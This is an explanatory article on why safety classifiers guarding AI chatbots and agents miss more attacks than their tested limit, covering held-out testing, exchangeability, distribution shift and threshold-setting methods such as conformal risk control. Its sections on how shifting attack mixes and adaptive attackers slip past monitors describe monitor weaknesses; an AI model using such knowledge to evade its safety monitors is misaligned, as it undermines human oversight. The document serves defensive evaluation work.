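# Why safety classifiers miss more attacks than their tested limit: distribution shift and the limits of held-out testing

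## What a miss-rate limit is and what a held-out test measures

A safety classifier decides whether an AI model's input, output or planned action is harmful. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use classifiers to block harmful content or send it for review. The classifier may be a small model built for the task, a large language model instructed to act as a judge, or a combination of these. No classifier catches everything, so developers often set a limit on the share of harmful inputs it may miss, then tune it on labelled examples until it stays within that limit. It can still miss a larger share of new inputs, partly because of chance, partly because of how the developers chose its settings, and partly because the world changed after they chose them.

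### A filter, a threshold and 200 attacks

Suppose a filter reads each prompt before it reaches a chatbot and gives it a *score* between 0 and 1, with higher scores for prompts that look more like attacks. An *attack* here means any input the filter should flag, and every other input is *benign*. The filter flags a prompt if its score is at or above a cut-off, the *threshold*. Its developers have 200 attacks with labels they trust, and they want the filter to miss at most 5% of attacks. Five per cent of 200 is ten, so they sort the scores from lowest to highest and can set the threshold as high as the eleventh-lowest, say 0.62. The filter then misses the ten attacks that score below the threshold and flags the other 190.

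Write $s(x)$ for the score of an input $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of attacks that the filter does not flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign inputs that it does flag:

$$M(\tau) = P(s(X) < \tau \mid X \text{ is an attack}), \qquad F(\tau) = P(s(X) \ge \tau \mid X \text{ is benign}).$$

The detection rate is $1 - M(\tau)$. The *miss-rate limit*, $\alpha$, is the highest miss rate that the developers will accept, here 0.05.

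They could lower the threshold further, but the filter would then block more benign prompts. Suppose they also have 10,000 benign prompts, of which 100 score at least 0.62 and 600 score at least 0.40, and that only four of the attacks score below 0.40. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.40 cuts the miss rate from 5% to 2% but raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 6%. The filter now blocks every prompt that scores between the two thresholds, whether it is an attack or benign, so moving the threshold can't reduce both rates at once. At a threshold of zero, the filter would catch every attack, but only by blocking every prompt. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for monitors that check a model's output as it is generated, though in that paper low scores indicate unsafe text.

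The miss rate is easy to confuse with the *false omission rate*, the share of attacks among the inputs that the filter lets through. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, set their limit on the false omission rate. In the example, 9,900 benign prompts pass along with the ten missed attacks, so the false omission rate is 10 in 9,910, about 0.1%. If the developers had collected only 200 benign prompts, with the same 1% of false alarms, it would be 10 in 208, or 4.8%. The miss rate is 5% in both cases, because it is calculated from attacks alone. Varoquaux, in lecture slides on evaluating classifiers, objects to a related measure because it describes the dataset as well as the classifier.

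Research papers often summarise a classifier's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign input. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing classifiers but of little help in predicting how many attacks one will miss at a particular threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) study monitors that reject a neural network's likely mistakes. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, they observe that a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but does not ensure that it is easy to find.

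A *decision policy* is the whole rule that determines which action to take on an input. The simplest kind is a single threshold. Another kind is a *cascade*, in which a classifier that uses little compute decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a classifier that uses more. The limit applies to the policy as a whole, so an attack that gets through counts as a miss no matter which classifier let it through.

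"At most 5% misses" can also be a weaker or a stronger claim. The weakest version covers only the 200 attacks. Stronger versions cover attacks that nobody has seen yet, and Schirmer and colleagues distinguish two of them. Control in expectation keeps the true miss rate at or below the limit on average, over all the samples of attacks that the developers might have drawn. Control with high probability keeps it at or below the limit for all but a small share $\delta$ of those samples, where $\delta$ is called the *violation probability*. With $\delta = 0.1$, if developers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh attacks each time, the resulting policy's true miss rate would exceed the limit in no more than about one repetition in ten.

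### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use *training data* to set the classifier's internal parameters, and they may reuse these examples as often as they like. Because the classifier is fitted to the training data, it does better on them than on new examples, so they give a poor estimate of its miss rate. Developers use *validation data* for choices made after training, such as where to set the threshold or which of several policies to adopt. They use *test data* only to measure a policy that will no longer change.

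Papers use different names for the data splits. Messoudi and Mansar call them fit, calibration and test data, and warn that "calibration" here means selecting a threshold, not turning scores into accurate probabilities. Dang and colleagues use a threshold optimisation set and a threshold evaluation set, which share no examples.

The 200 attacks in the example are validation data, which the developers used to pick a threshold that would give ten misses. A poor filter would also have missed ten, but at a lower threshold and with more false alarms. To learn how often the filter misses attacks, the developers need a *held-out* batch, meaning one they did not use to choose the threshold.

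A test set gives a fair estimate of the miss rate only if developers don't use its results to adjust the filter or its threshold. If the filter misses 16 of 200 test attacks and the developers lower the threshold until it misses 10, they have used the test set as validation data and no longer have a held-out set for measuring the miss rate. A Google blog post about machine-learning competitions explains that once a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout data, which violates the method's assumption that the two are independent.

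### Exchangeability

Even an untouched test set is informative about future attacks only if those attacks resemble the tested ones in a sense statisticians call *exchangeability*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, informally describe an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, $(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$ is exchangeable if it has the same joint distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every reordering $\sigma$ of the indices. Under exchangeability, a new attack has "no special status" among the old ones (*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, 2025). If it were shuffled in with the 200 old attacks, someone who read all 201 could do no better than chance at picking it out.

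This means that, leaving ties aside, the new attack's score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands below the eleventh-lowest of the 200 old scores is therefore 11 in 201, or 5.5%, which is slightly over the limit even when nothing has changed. If the developers fixed the policy before testing, the test miss rate equals the future miss rate on average, because each test attack represents future attacks as well as any other. Both results hold regardless of how the filter works or whether its scores are meaningful as probabilities.

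Exchangeable examples all have the same distribution, but they need not be independent. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that averaging several processes that each produce independent examples usually gives examples that are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two tools every attacker uses this month. The order of the month's attacks carries no information, but the first attack reveals which tool the others use. A test on 200 of these attacks would predict the miss rate for the rest of the month well, but it could not be relied on for the next month, when a new toss decides the tool.

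Real traffic rarely meets the condition exactly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points to multi-turn conversations and sudden spikes, which make prompts that arrive close together similar. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on safety checks for AI agents, adds drift within a single task as the agent's situation changes from step to step. An attacker who rewrites each prompt based on what the filter has blocked also produces a sequence whose order matters.

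### Splitting the gap between the limit and the deployed miss rate

Three miss rates of the same policy need separate symbols. $\hat M_{\text{val}}$ is the rate that the developers observe on their validation data. $M_{\text{val}}$ is the true rate on the validation distribution, that is, the rate they would see with unlimited attacks from the same source. $M_{\text{dep}}$ is the rate in deployment. The amount by which the deployed rate exceeds the limit is then

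$$M_{\text{dep}} - \alpha = \underbrace{(\hat M_{\text{val}} - \alpha)}_{\text{margin}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{val}} - \hat M_{\text{val}})}_{\text{sampling and selection}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{dep}} - M_{\text{val}})}_{\text{shift}}.$$

This holds for any numbers because the middle quantities cancel. Suppose the developers set the threshold a little lower, at the tenth-lowest score, so that the filter misses nine of the 200 attacks, or 4.5%. Suppose also that the true miss rate on that source is 6% and that 11% of attacks get through in deployment. The filter then exceeds its 5% limit by 6 percentage points. The margin contributes −0.5 points, sampling and selection contribute 1.5, and shift contributes 5.

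The developers know and control the margin, which is zero or negative for any policy that passed validation. The sampling and selection term exists because 200 attacks are only a sample. If the developers had fixed the policy before looking at the data, this term would average zero over many samples. But they keep a policy because it did well on the sample, which can be partly luck, so the term tends to be positive. A held-out test on fresh attacks from the same source estimates $M_{\text{val}}$, so it reveals this term. It cannot measure the shift term, which depends on inputs from other sources.

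In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a similar split for image recognition. They divided the difference between a model's error on an old test set and its error on a newly collected one into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and the sampling error of the new set. With the signs reversed, the adaptivity gap corresponds to sampling and selection, and the distribution gap corresponds to shift. Their sampling error also has a counterpart when someone estimates the deployed miss rate from a finite batch of reviewed traffic. They point out that, for a single model, it is unclear how to tell the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Similarly, if the filter's developers have only the 11% and no fresh test on the original source, they cannot tell how much of the excess was already there on the day of release.

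More data of the same kind shrinks only the sampling and selection term. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a similar error budget for classifiers that may abstain. Its statistical term is of the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ for $n$ examples, so four times as many examples halve it. For a miss rate, $n$ counts only attacks, so another 10,000 benign prompts would not reduce this term. A larger sample does not shrink the margin by itself, but it lets the developers choose a smaller one. A million attacks from the old source would determine $M_{\text{val}}$ almost exactly but would not change the shift term, which is the difference between $M_{\text{val}}$ and $M_{\text{dep}}$. Rabanser and Papernot accordingly count shift as a separate slack with its own remedies, such as giving more weight to the examples that resemble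 deployment.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, use the same distinction to explain why a system exceeds its limit. If the developers tuned the threshold to meet the limit on the sample and made no allowance for chance, the system never had a guarantee. If they made a proper allowance and policies still exceed the limit more often than $\delta$ permits, the exchangeability assumption has failed.

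### What can change after validation

Shift covers several different changes, and some of them leave the miss rate alone.

Attackers may find a new trick, switch to another language or hide a request inside a piece of code. This changes the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which is about a filter with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, therefore excludes such attacks from the threats to that guarantee, though it notes that they affect detection.

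A change in the benign traffic directly affects the false-alarm rate, not the miss rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors (classifiers that look for prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules), uses the term *calibration transfer* for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate from one benign source to another. It warns that curated collections of instructions can differ substantially from what real users type. The miss rate can still rise indirectly, because developers who see too many false alarms may raise the threshold, and more attacks then score below it. Some developers choose the threshold on benign data from the start to keep false alarms within a set limit, but *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that this does not by itself bound the miss rate.

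The mix of attacks can change even if no single attack is new. Call a group of attacks that share a method or a source an *attack family*. If family $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of all attacks and the filter misses a share $M_g$ of that family, the overall miss rate is

$$M = \sum_g w_g M_g.$$

Suppose 90% of the validation attacks are role-play prompts and 10% are encoded text, and the filter misses 2% of the role-play prompts and 32% of the encoded text. The overall miss rate is 5%, right at the limit. If attackers come to use the two methods equally often, the overall rate rises to 17%, even though the filter's miss rate for each method hasn't changed. Zhou and Wang make the general point that a guarantee from pooled data is an average over the mix of groups in those data. A monitor that tracks one overall score may also fail to detect the change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation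 for Deployed Safety Classifiers* acknowledges this weakness for shifts confined to one category of harm.

If attacks become twice as common but the mix of attacks stays the same, twice as many get through and the miss rate does not change. *What Can Be Enforced?* lists a change in class shares among the things that can break exchangeability. Such a change can break it for the stream of all inputs, but the attacks taken by themselves may remain exchangeable.

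The miss rate can also jump when the definition of harm changes, even if the users, attackers and filter stay the same. Suppose the operator extends its rules to cover a kind of medical advice that it used to allow. Prompts asking for that advice now count as attacks, but the filter still gives them the same low scores and misses them. The old validation set won't show the increase until someone relabels it.

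The scores can also change. After developers retrain the filter, or reword the instructions of a language model that acts as a judge, a score of 0.62 may not mean what it did before. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. When developers update that model, the probe can give different scores to the same prompts, even if the probe and its threshold stay the same.

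## A threshold set exactly at the limit, with no change in the data

A filter can miss more attacks than its limit allows without any of these changes. Suppose every future attack comes from the same source as the 200 validation attacks, and the developers set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, so that the filter misses ten of the 200, or exactly 5%. The true miss rate is then probably above 5%. If the developers repeated this with fresh samples of 200 attacks, about 58% of the samples would give a threshold that is too high.

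### Where the 58% comes from

Suppose the developers draw $n$ validation attacks independently from one source, and no two attacks have the same score. They sort the scores from lowest to highest, $S_{(1)} < \dots < S_{(n)}$, and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest, $S_{(k)}$. The filter misses $k-1$ of the validation attacks. Its true miss rate, $M_{\text{val}}$, is the share of all attacks from that source that score below $S_{(k)}$.

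Let $U_i$ be the share of all attacks from the source that score lower than attack $i$. Because attack $i$ is a random draw, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of attacks by score, so $U_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1. This is true for any filter, whatever the distribution of its scores. Since the $U_i$ have the same order as the scores, the true miss rate at the threshold $S_{(k)}$ is $U_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers.

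The true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ when $U_{(k)} > \alpha$, which happens when at most $k-1$ of the $n$ numbers are $\alpha$ or less. Each number is $\alpha$ or less with probability $\alpha$, so the count follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(M_{\text{val}} > \alpha) = P(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le k-1) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

In the example, the count is the number of validation attacks among the hardest 5% of all attacks, those with the lowest scores. A sample of 200 contains ten of these on average. If it contains eleven or more, the eleventh-lowest score lies within the hardest 5%, and the filter stays within its limit. If it contains ten or fewer, the threshold lies above the hardest 5%, so the filter misses all of those attacks and some others. The binomial probability of ten or fewer is 58.3%.

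The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of the true miss rate. For $U_{(k)}$ to land in a tiny interval at $u$, $k-1$ of the numbers must fall below the interval, one inside it and $n-k$ above it. The density is therefore

$$\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\,u^{k-1}(1-u)^{n-k},$$

which is the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$. For the eleventh-lowest of 200 scores the mean is 11/201, or 5.5%, the same figure that the ranking argument gave earlier for the next attack. The spread matters more than the half-point excess, because in one sample out of twenty the true miss rate is above 8.3%.

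Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show the effect in a simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 points from two overlapping bell curves, and tuned a threshold on each so that the error on one class was at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. It could hardly have helped, because there was no model to train, and averaging the error over five equal parts of the data gives the error on the whole sample.

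Collecting more attacks makes the excess smaller but hardly less likely. With 20,000 attacks and 1,000 allowed misses, the true miss rate still exceeds 5% in about 51% of samples, but the standard deviation of that rate falls from 1.6 percentage points to about 0.15.

### A limit that holds on average

Allowing one miss fewer is enough to bring the average back under the limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general rule for choosing a setting such as a threshold. If $\hat R$ is the average loss on the validation data and $B$ is the largest loss that a single example can cause, the setting must satisfy

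$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

For a miss rate, each attack causes a loss of 1 if the filter misses it and 0 if not, so $B = 1$ and the rule becomes

$$\frac{\text{misses} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 200 attacks and a 5% limit, the number of misses plus one can be at most 10.05, so the rule allows nine.

If the developers could also see the next attack, they could choose the highest threshold at which the filter misses at most 5% of all 201 attacks. By exchangeability, the new attack is equally likely to be any of the 201, so the chance that the filter misses it would be at most 5%. Because the developers can't see the new attack, they count it as a miss in advance, which makes their actual threshold no higher than this one. A lower threshold never misses an attack that a higher one catches, so the chance of missing the new attack is still at most 5%. For continuous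 scores, it is exactly 10/201, or about 4.98%.

The argument holds only if every stricter setting catches everything a looser one catches. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. A single threshold always has the property, but a policy with several interacting thresholds may not.

The 4.98% is an average over all the samples the developers might have drawn. With the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, the true miss rate still exceeds 5% whenever the sample contains nine or fewer of the hardest 5% of attacks, which happens in about 45% of samples.

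The experiments in *Conformal Risk Control* show the same pattern. In one, a model marked the pixels that belong to polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the mean miss rate was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 points. In another, a model listed the objects in photographs. With 4,000 calibration images, the mean was 9.96% and the standard deviation was 0.52 points. Both means are below the limit, but the gaps are small compared with the spread. If the results were roughly symmetric around the mean, almost half of the splits must have exceeded the limit. Part of the spread comes from measuring the miss rate on a limited test set, which had only 781 images in each split of the polyp data.

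### Which kind of limit one deployed threshold needs

An operator usually draws one validation sample, uses it to set one threshold and keeps that threshold for months. If the sample happened to contain few hard attacks, the filter will miss more attacks than its limit allows for as long as the threshold stays in place. The average across all possible samples is still within the limit, but only because other samples would have given stricter thresholds, which the operator isn't using. The operator needs a limit that holds with high probability for the one threshold in use.

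An average is the right measure for someone who relies on many thresholds at once. Suppose a vendor tunes a separate filter for each of 500 customers, using 200 fresh attacks for each, and all the customers face about the same number of attacks. If the vendor allows nine misses for each filter, the miss rate across all customers will be close to 5%, but about 225 of them will have a filter whose miss rate exceeds the limit.

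Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, defend the average kind of guarantee for systems that warn drivers of danger. They conclude that 30 examples of dangerous situations are enough to tune such a system to a 5% miss rate, provided that the limit applies to the chance of missing any one dangerous situation. They argue that few drivers ever face more than one collision, so a driver has little reason to care whether one failure makes others more likely. They concede that a company with a large fleet may find the guarantee less reassuring, because its failures could happen together.

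An operator with one chatbot applies the same threshold to thousands of attacks, so if that threshold is too high, more attacks get through across the board. With 30 example attacks and a 5% limit, the conformal rule allows no misses among them, but the true miss rate still exceeds 5% with probability $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. The rule requires at least 19 examples for a 5% limit, and with 19 the probability is 38%.

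### The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues designed their algorithm so that its limit holds with high probability. It follows the *Neyman-Pearson* approach to classification, which keeps one kind of error below a fixed limit while making the other as rare as possible. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score.

In their notation, the protected class is class 0, and misclassifying a member of it is a type I error. Here the protected class is attacks, so a type I error is a missed attack and a type II error is a false alarm. Their scores are higher for the unprotected class, whereas the scores here are higher for attacks.

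The developers begin by splitting their attacks at random into two halves. They train the classifier on one half together with the benign examples, then score the other half, which the classifier has never seen. For each possible number of misses $m$ among these $n$ held-back attacks, they calculate the violation probability

$$v(m) = P(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le m),$$

and choose the largest $m$ for which $v(m) \le \delta$. The threshold goes at the score ranked $m+1$ from the bottom. For 200 held-back attacks, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, four misses give a violation probability of 2.6% and five give 6.2%. The algorithm therefore allows four.

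| Rule for 200 attacks and a 5% limit | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune to the limit | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Umbrella algorithm, $\delta = 10\%$ | 5 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Umbrella algorithm, $\delta = 5\%$ | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The actual violation probability is often well below $\delta$ because the number of misses must be a whole number. If some attacks have equal scores, $v(m)$ is only an upper bound on this probability. The filter flags everything that scores at or above the threshold, so ties at the threshold can only reduce the misses.

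Developers can also repeat the random split several times and let the resulting classifiers vote. In one simulation with logistic regression, using fifteen splits instead of one reduced the violation rate from 2.3% to 0.5%, while the average type II error stayed at about 33%. The mathematical guarantee covers only a single split, so the evidence for voting comes from simulations.

Both the algorithm and the binomial formula behind it assume that the attacks are independent draws from one source, whereas conformal risk control needs only exchangeability. The difference matters if the 200 attacks are ten originals reworded twenty times each, because that sample contains much less information about new attacks than 200 independent draws would.

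### How many attacks the developers need

The strictest option for developers who use the order of the scores is to put the threshold at the lowest validation score, so that the filter misses none of the sample. The true miss rate then exceeds $\alpha$ only if the sample contains no attack from the hardest share $\alpha$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. If even this option exceeds $\delta$, no higher threshold can do better. The sample must therefore satisfy

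$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha = \delta = 5\%$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so the developers need at least 59 attacks that they did not use for training. Raising $\delta$ to 10% reduces the minimum to 45, and raising $\alpha$ to 10% while keeping $\delta$ at 5% reduces it to 29. (The 2016 paper swaps these last two figures.) A stricter limit of $\alpha = 1\%$, with $\delta$ still at 5%, increases the minimum to 299.

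The umbrella algorithm's minimum of 59 examples can be hard to meet, because the class that needs protection is often the rare one. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) discusses a lung cancer data set with 181 patients, of whom only 31 have the rarer of two cancers. Even if none of the 31 were used for training, they would be little more than half the required number. The paper's remedy is to assume that the measurements follow bell curves with a common shape and to calculate the threshold from the fitted curves. This removes the minimum, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption. That assumption would be risky for attacks on a chatbot, since a few unusual methods may produce scores far below the rest.

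### The price in false alarms

In the running example, four of the 200 attacks score below 0.40. If the fifth-lowest score is exactly 0.40, the umbrella algorithm sets the threshold there instead of at 0.62, and the filter blocks 500 more of the 10,000 benign prompts. The attacks and the filter have not changed, and these extra false alarms occur only because the developers have no more than 200 attacks to learn from.

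The increase in false alarms depends heavily on how well the classifier separates the two classes. Tong and colleagues tested the algorithm on gene measurements from 498 tumours, 176 of them from high-risk patients, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10%. They compared it with each classifier's usual cut-off, which minimises the total number of errors. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the average share of high-risk tumours missed fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, and false alarms rose from 5.7% to 12.9%. For naive Bayes, a weaker method, misses fell from 10.6% to 1.9%, but false alarms rose from 14% to 76%. Few users would keep a filter with that many false alarms, even though its miss rate is well within the limit.

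The random forest exceeded 10% misses in 11% of the test splits, slightly more often than $\delta$ allows. This is weak evidence against the algorithm, because each test set contained only about 44 high-risk tumours, and a forest with a true miss rate below 10% would sometimes miss more than 10% of so small a sample. The experiment also tested a third cut-off, tuned to 10% misses on the classifier's training data. With that cut-off, the random forest missed 53% of the high-risk tumours in the test sets, because it had fitted the training examples so closely that it scored them far more accurately than new tumours.

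A larger sample of attacks allows a higher threshold, so the filter blocks fewer benign prompts. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the algorithm allows the filter to miss 2% of the attacks in a sample of 200, 3.8% in a sample of 1,000 and about 4.6% in a sample of 10,000.

### Testing a fixed filter on fresh attacks

Developers who have already fixed a filter and its threshold face a different task. They run it on $n$ fresh attacks, it misses $m$, and they want to know which true miss rates could plausibly have produced that result. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* answers this with the binomial distribution itself instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its one-sided upper limit, $p_U$, is the miss rate at which a result this good or better would have probability $\delta$:

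$$P(\text{Bin}(n, p_U) \le m) = \delta.$$

If the filter misses ten of 200 fresh attacks, the upper limit on its true miss rate is 8.3% at 95% confidence. A two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. So a filter that misses exactly 5% in a test could have a true miss rate almost twice as high. The exact binomial calculation behind these limits also works when the filter misses nothing. With no misses in 59 attacks, it gives an upper limit of 4.95%, whereas the usual bell-curve formula would give an interval of zero width.

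The upper limit of 8.3% equals the true miss rate that one tuned threshold in twenty exceeds, because the same binomial sum produces both. An upper limit at or below $\alpha$ means that $P(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le m) \le \delta$, which is the condition the umbrella algorithm uses. Four misses in 200 give an upper limit of 4.5% and pass, while five give 5.2% and fail. When developers tune a threshold, they choose the number of misses in advance, and the true miss rate depends on the sample. A fixed filter already has a set true miss rate, so only the number of misses in its test depends on the sample.

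The umbrella algorithm's guarantee comes from the validation sample, so it doesn't require a separate test set. But the developers must choose the allowed number of misses before they look at the results. If they compare several filters and keep the one that looks best, the sum no longer gives the violation probability.

Looser formulas need much more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* outlines a way to set a threshold on safe examples and adds an allowance of $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the target, where $m$ is now the number of examples. Applied to 200 attacks with $\delta = 5\%$, the allowance would be 9.6 percentage points, almost twice the 5% limit. Reducing it to 5 points would take 738 attacks, while the exact calculation requires 59. In return, the allowance covers every possible threshold at once.

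### Both kinds of guarantee in work from 2026

Recent papers on monitoring AI systems use both control on average and control with high probability, and "risk control" can mean either. Schirmer and colleagues compared the two on monitors that read a model's output as it appears. They used conformal risk control for the first, and for the second they chose a threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the error stayed within the limit. When they limited false alarms, the average rule caught more of the unsafe outputs, as expected from a less cautious threshold. They recommend the high-probability rule where a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration examples.

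In an appendix they limit missed detections instead, and they say they know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on this rate. The task was to spot wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Both rules kept missed detections within the limit, but when the limit was low, the false-alarm rate was high. It was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a Mistral model that solved 26%. Only wrong solutions count towards the sample size, so a thousand of Haiku's solutions would provide about a hundred useful examples. Developers of a good model face the same shortage of examples when they look for its rare harmful outputs.

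*CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit harmful actions by AI agents that operate a phone. Its guarantee therefore concerns the expected rate of harmful actions, not the rate under the one threshold that a user's phone will have. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which lets a model decline to answer when it is too uncertain, provides a high-probability guarantee instead. It offers the Clopper-Pearson upper limit as one way to bound the share of bad answers among those the model gives.

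Some systems combine the two. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, limits invented statements with conformal risk control. Limiting omissions requires choosing two settings instead of one, so for those it uses Learn-Then-Test, a high-probability method that doesn't require stricter settings to catch everything that looser ones do. Outside language models, *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) limits the share of fires that a camera-based alarm misses, and cites the umbrella algorithm alongside conformal methods.

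*ConformalGuard* measures how much the false-alarm rate varies between calibration samples. Its 1% limit applies to false alarms, which are legitimate emails flagged by a phishing filter. With 100 calibration emails, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6%, but the standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points, and the paper warns that individual samples can exceed the limit. By the binomial formula, a threshold set above the scores of all 100 emails would give a false-alarm rate above 1% in $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of samples. With 1,000 emails, the measured standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

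The same paper includes classifiers that give many inputs the same score. Claude Sonnet 4, asked for the probability that an email was phishing, used only 11 different scores, and GPT-4o used ten. Claude's threshold was tuned on validation data for a 1% false-alarm rate, but the rate on the test emails was 4%. The validation data had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to plausibly explain the gap. More likely, the threshold fell on a score shared by many emails, and the filter flagged all of them. Conformal calibration lowered Claude's false-alarm rate to 0.8% and its detection rate from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, the next stricter score was much further away, and detection fell from 89% to 56%. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers produced 105 different scores and a detection rate of 73%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

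## Choosing the best of many thresholds and policies

The umbrella algorithm's allowance of four misses in 200 attacks applies to a single classifier, but developers usually compare several. They test different models, wordings of a judge's instructions and pairs of cascade thresholds on the same validation attacks, then keep whichever does best. The winner's result partly reflects luck on those attacks, so its validation miss rate tends to be lower than its true miss rate.

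### The luckiest of twenty filters

Suppose the developers compare twenty filters, and every one of them has a true miss rate of 8%, well above the 5% limit. On 200 validation attacks, such a filter misses 16 on average. The chance that it misses ten or fewer, and so appears to meet the limit, is

$$P(\text{Bin}(200, 0.08) \le 10) = 6.9\%.$$

If the twenty filters make independent errors, the chance that at least one appears to meet the limit is $1 - (1 - 0.069)^{20}$, or 76%. In slightly more than half of such comparisons, the best filter misses nine attacks or fewer. The developers would then report a miss rate of 4.5% or less for a filter that misses 8% of attacks. On 200 new attacks, the chosen filter would have a 6.9% chance of missing ten or fewer.

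In practice the filters' errors are correlated, because an attack that is hard for one filter is often hard for the others. If all twenty were copies of one filter, the chance of a false success would fall back to 6.9%. If they were four unrelated filters, each in five almost identical versions, it would be about 25%. A hundred thresholds on one score therefore offer far fewer chances of a lucky result than a hundred unrelated classifiers. Choosing the best of a hundred copies of a probe trained from different random seeds, as Google did for its Gemini models, falls somewhere in between.

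Correlation also has a drawback. If the validation sample happens to contain few hard attacks, all the filters look good at once, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

Developers tend to make the bias worse by choosing the policy with the fewest false alarms among those that stay within the limit on the validation data. Policies with few false alarms generally miss more attacks, so this rule favours those whose true miss rate is close to the limit or above it.

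### Learn then Test

Allowing each filter fewer misses is not enough by itself when many filters are tested. A filter with a true miss rate just above 5% has a 2.6% chance of missing four or fewer of 200 attacks. With twenty independent filters like this, there is a 41% chance that at least one does so. *Learn then Test* (2021) accounts for the number of candidates by treating each one as a hypothesis to test.

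For each policy $j$, the null hypothesis is that its true miss rate exceeds the limit. The developers certify the policy only if the validation data give strong evidence against that hypothesis. They measure the evidence with a *p-value*, the probability that a policy exactly at the limit would miss as few attacks as this one did, or fewer. If policy $j$ misses $m_j$ of $n$ attacks,

$$p_j = P(\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le m_j).$$

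For a single policy, this is the umbrella algorithm's test, and the developers certify the policy if $p_j \le \delta$. With several policies, they need a correction to keep the chance of certifying any bad policy at or below $\delta$.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides $\delta$ by the number of policies. With twenty policies, each p-value must be at most 0.0025, which allows two misses in 200 attacks instead of four. Each bad policy then has at most a 0.25% chance of passing, so the chance that any bad policy passes is at most 5%, however the policies are correlated. The correction is stricter than necessary if many of the policies are nearly the same. With 200 candidate thresholds, it would allow no misses.

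*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing $\delta$. Before looking at the validation results, the developers order the policies, usually from the most cautious to the least. They test each in turn at the full level $\delta$ and stop at the first failure. They may then use any policy that passed, such as the one with the fewest false alarms.

This works because the developers stop testing at the first failure. They can certify a policy whose true miss rate exceeds the limit only if the first such policy in the order passes its test, and it passes with probability at most $\delta$.

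For thresholds on a single score, the natural order is from lowest to highest. The number of misses never falls as the threshold rises, so with 200 attacks the developers stop once it exceeds four, as in the umbrella algorithm. For policies with several thresholds, misses may rise and fall from one policy to the next. The order then matters a great deal, because one poor policy near the start prevents the developers from testing better ones later.

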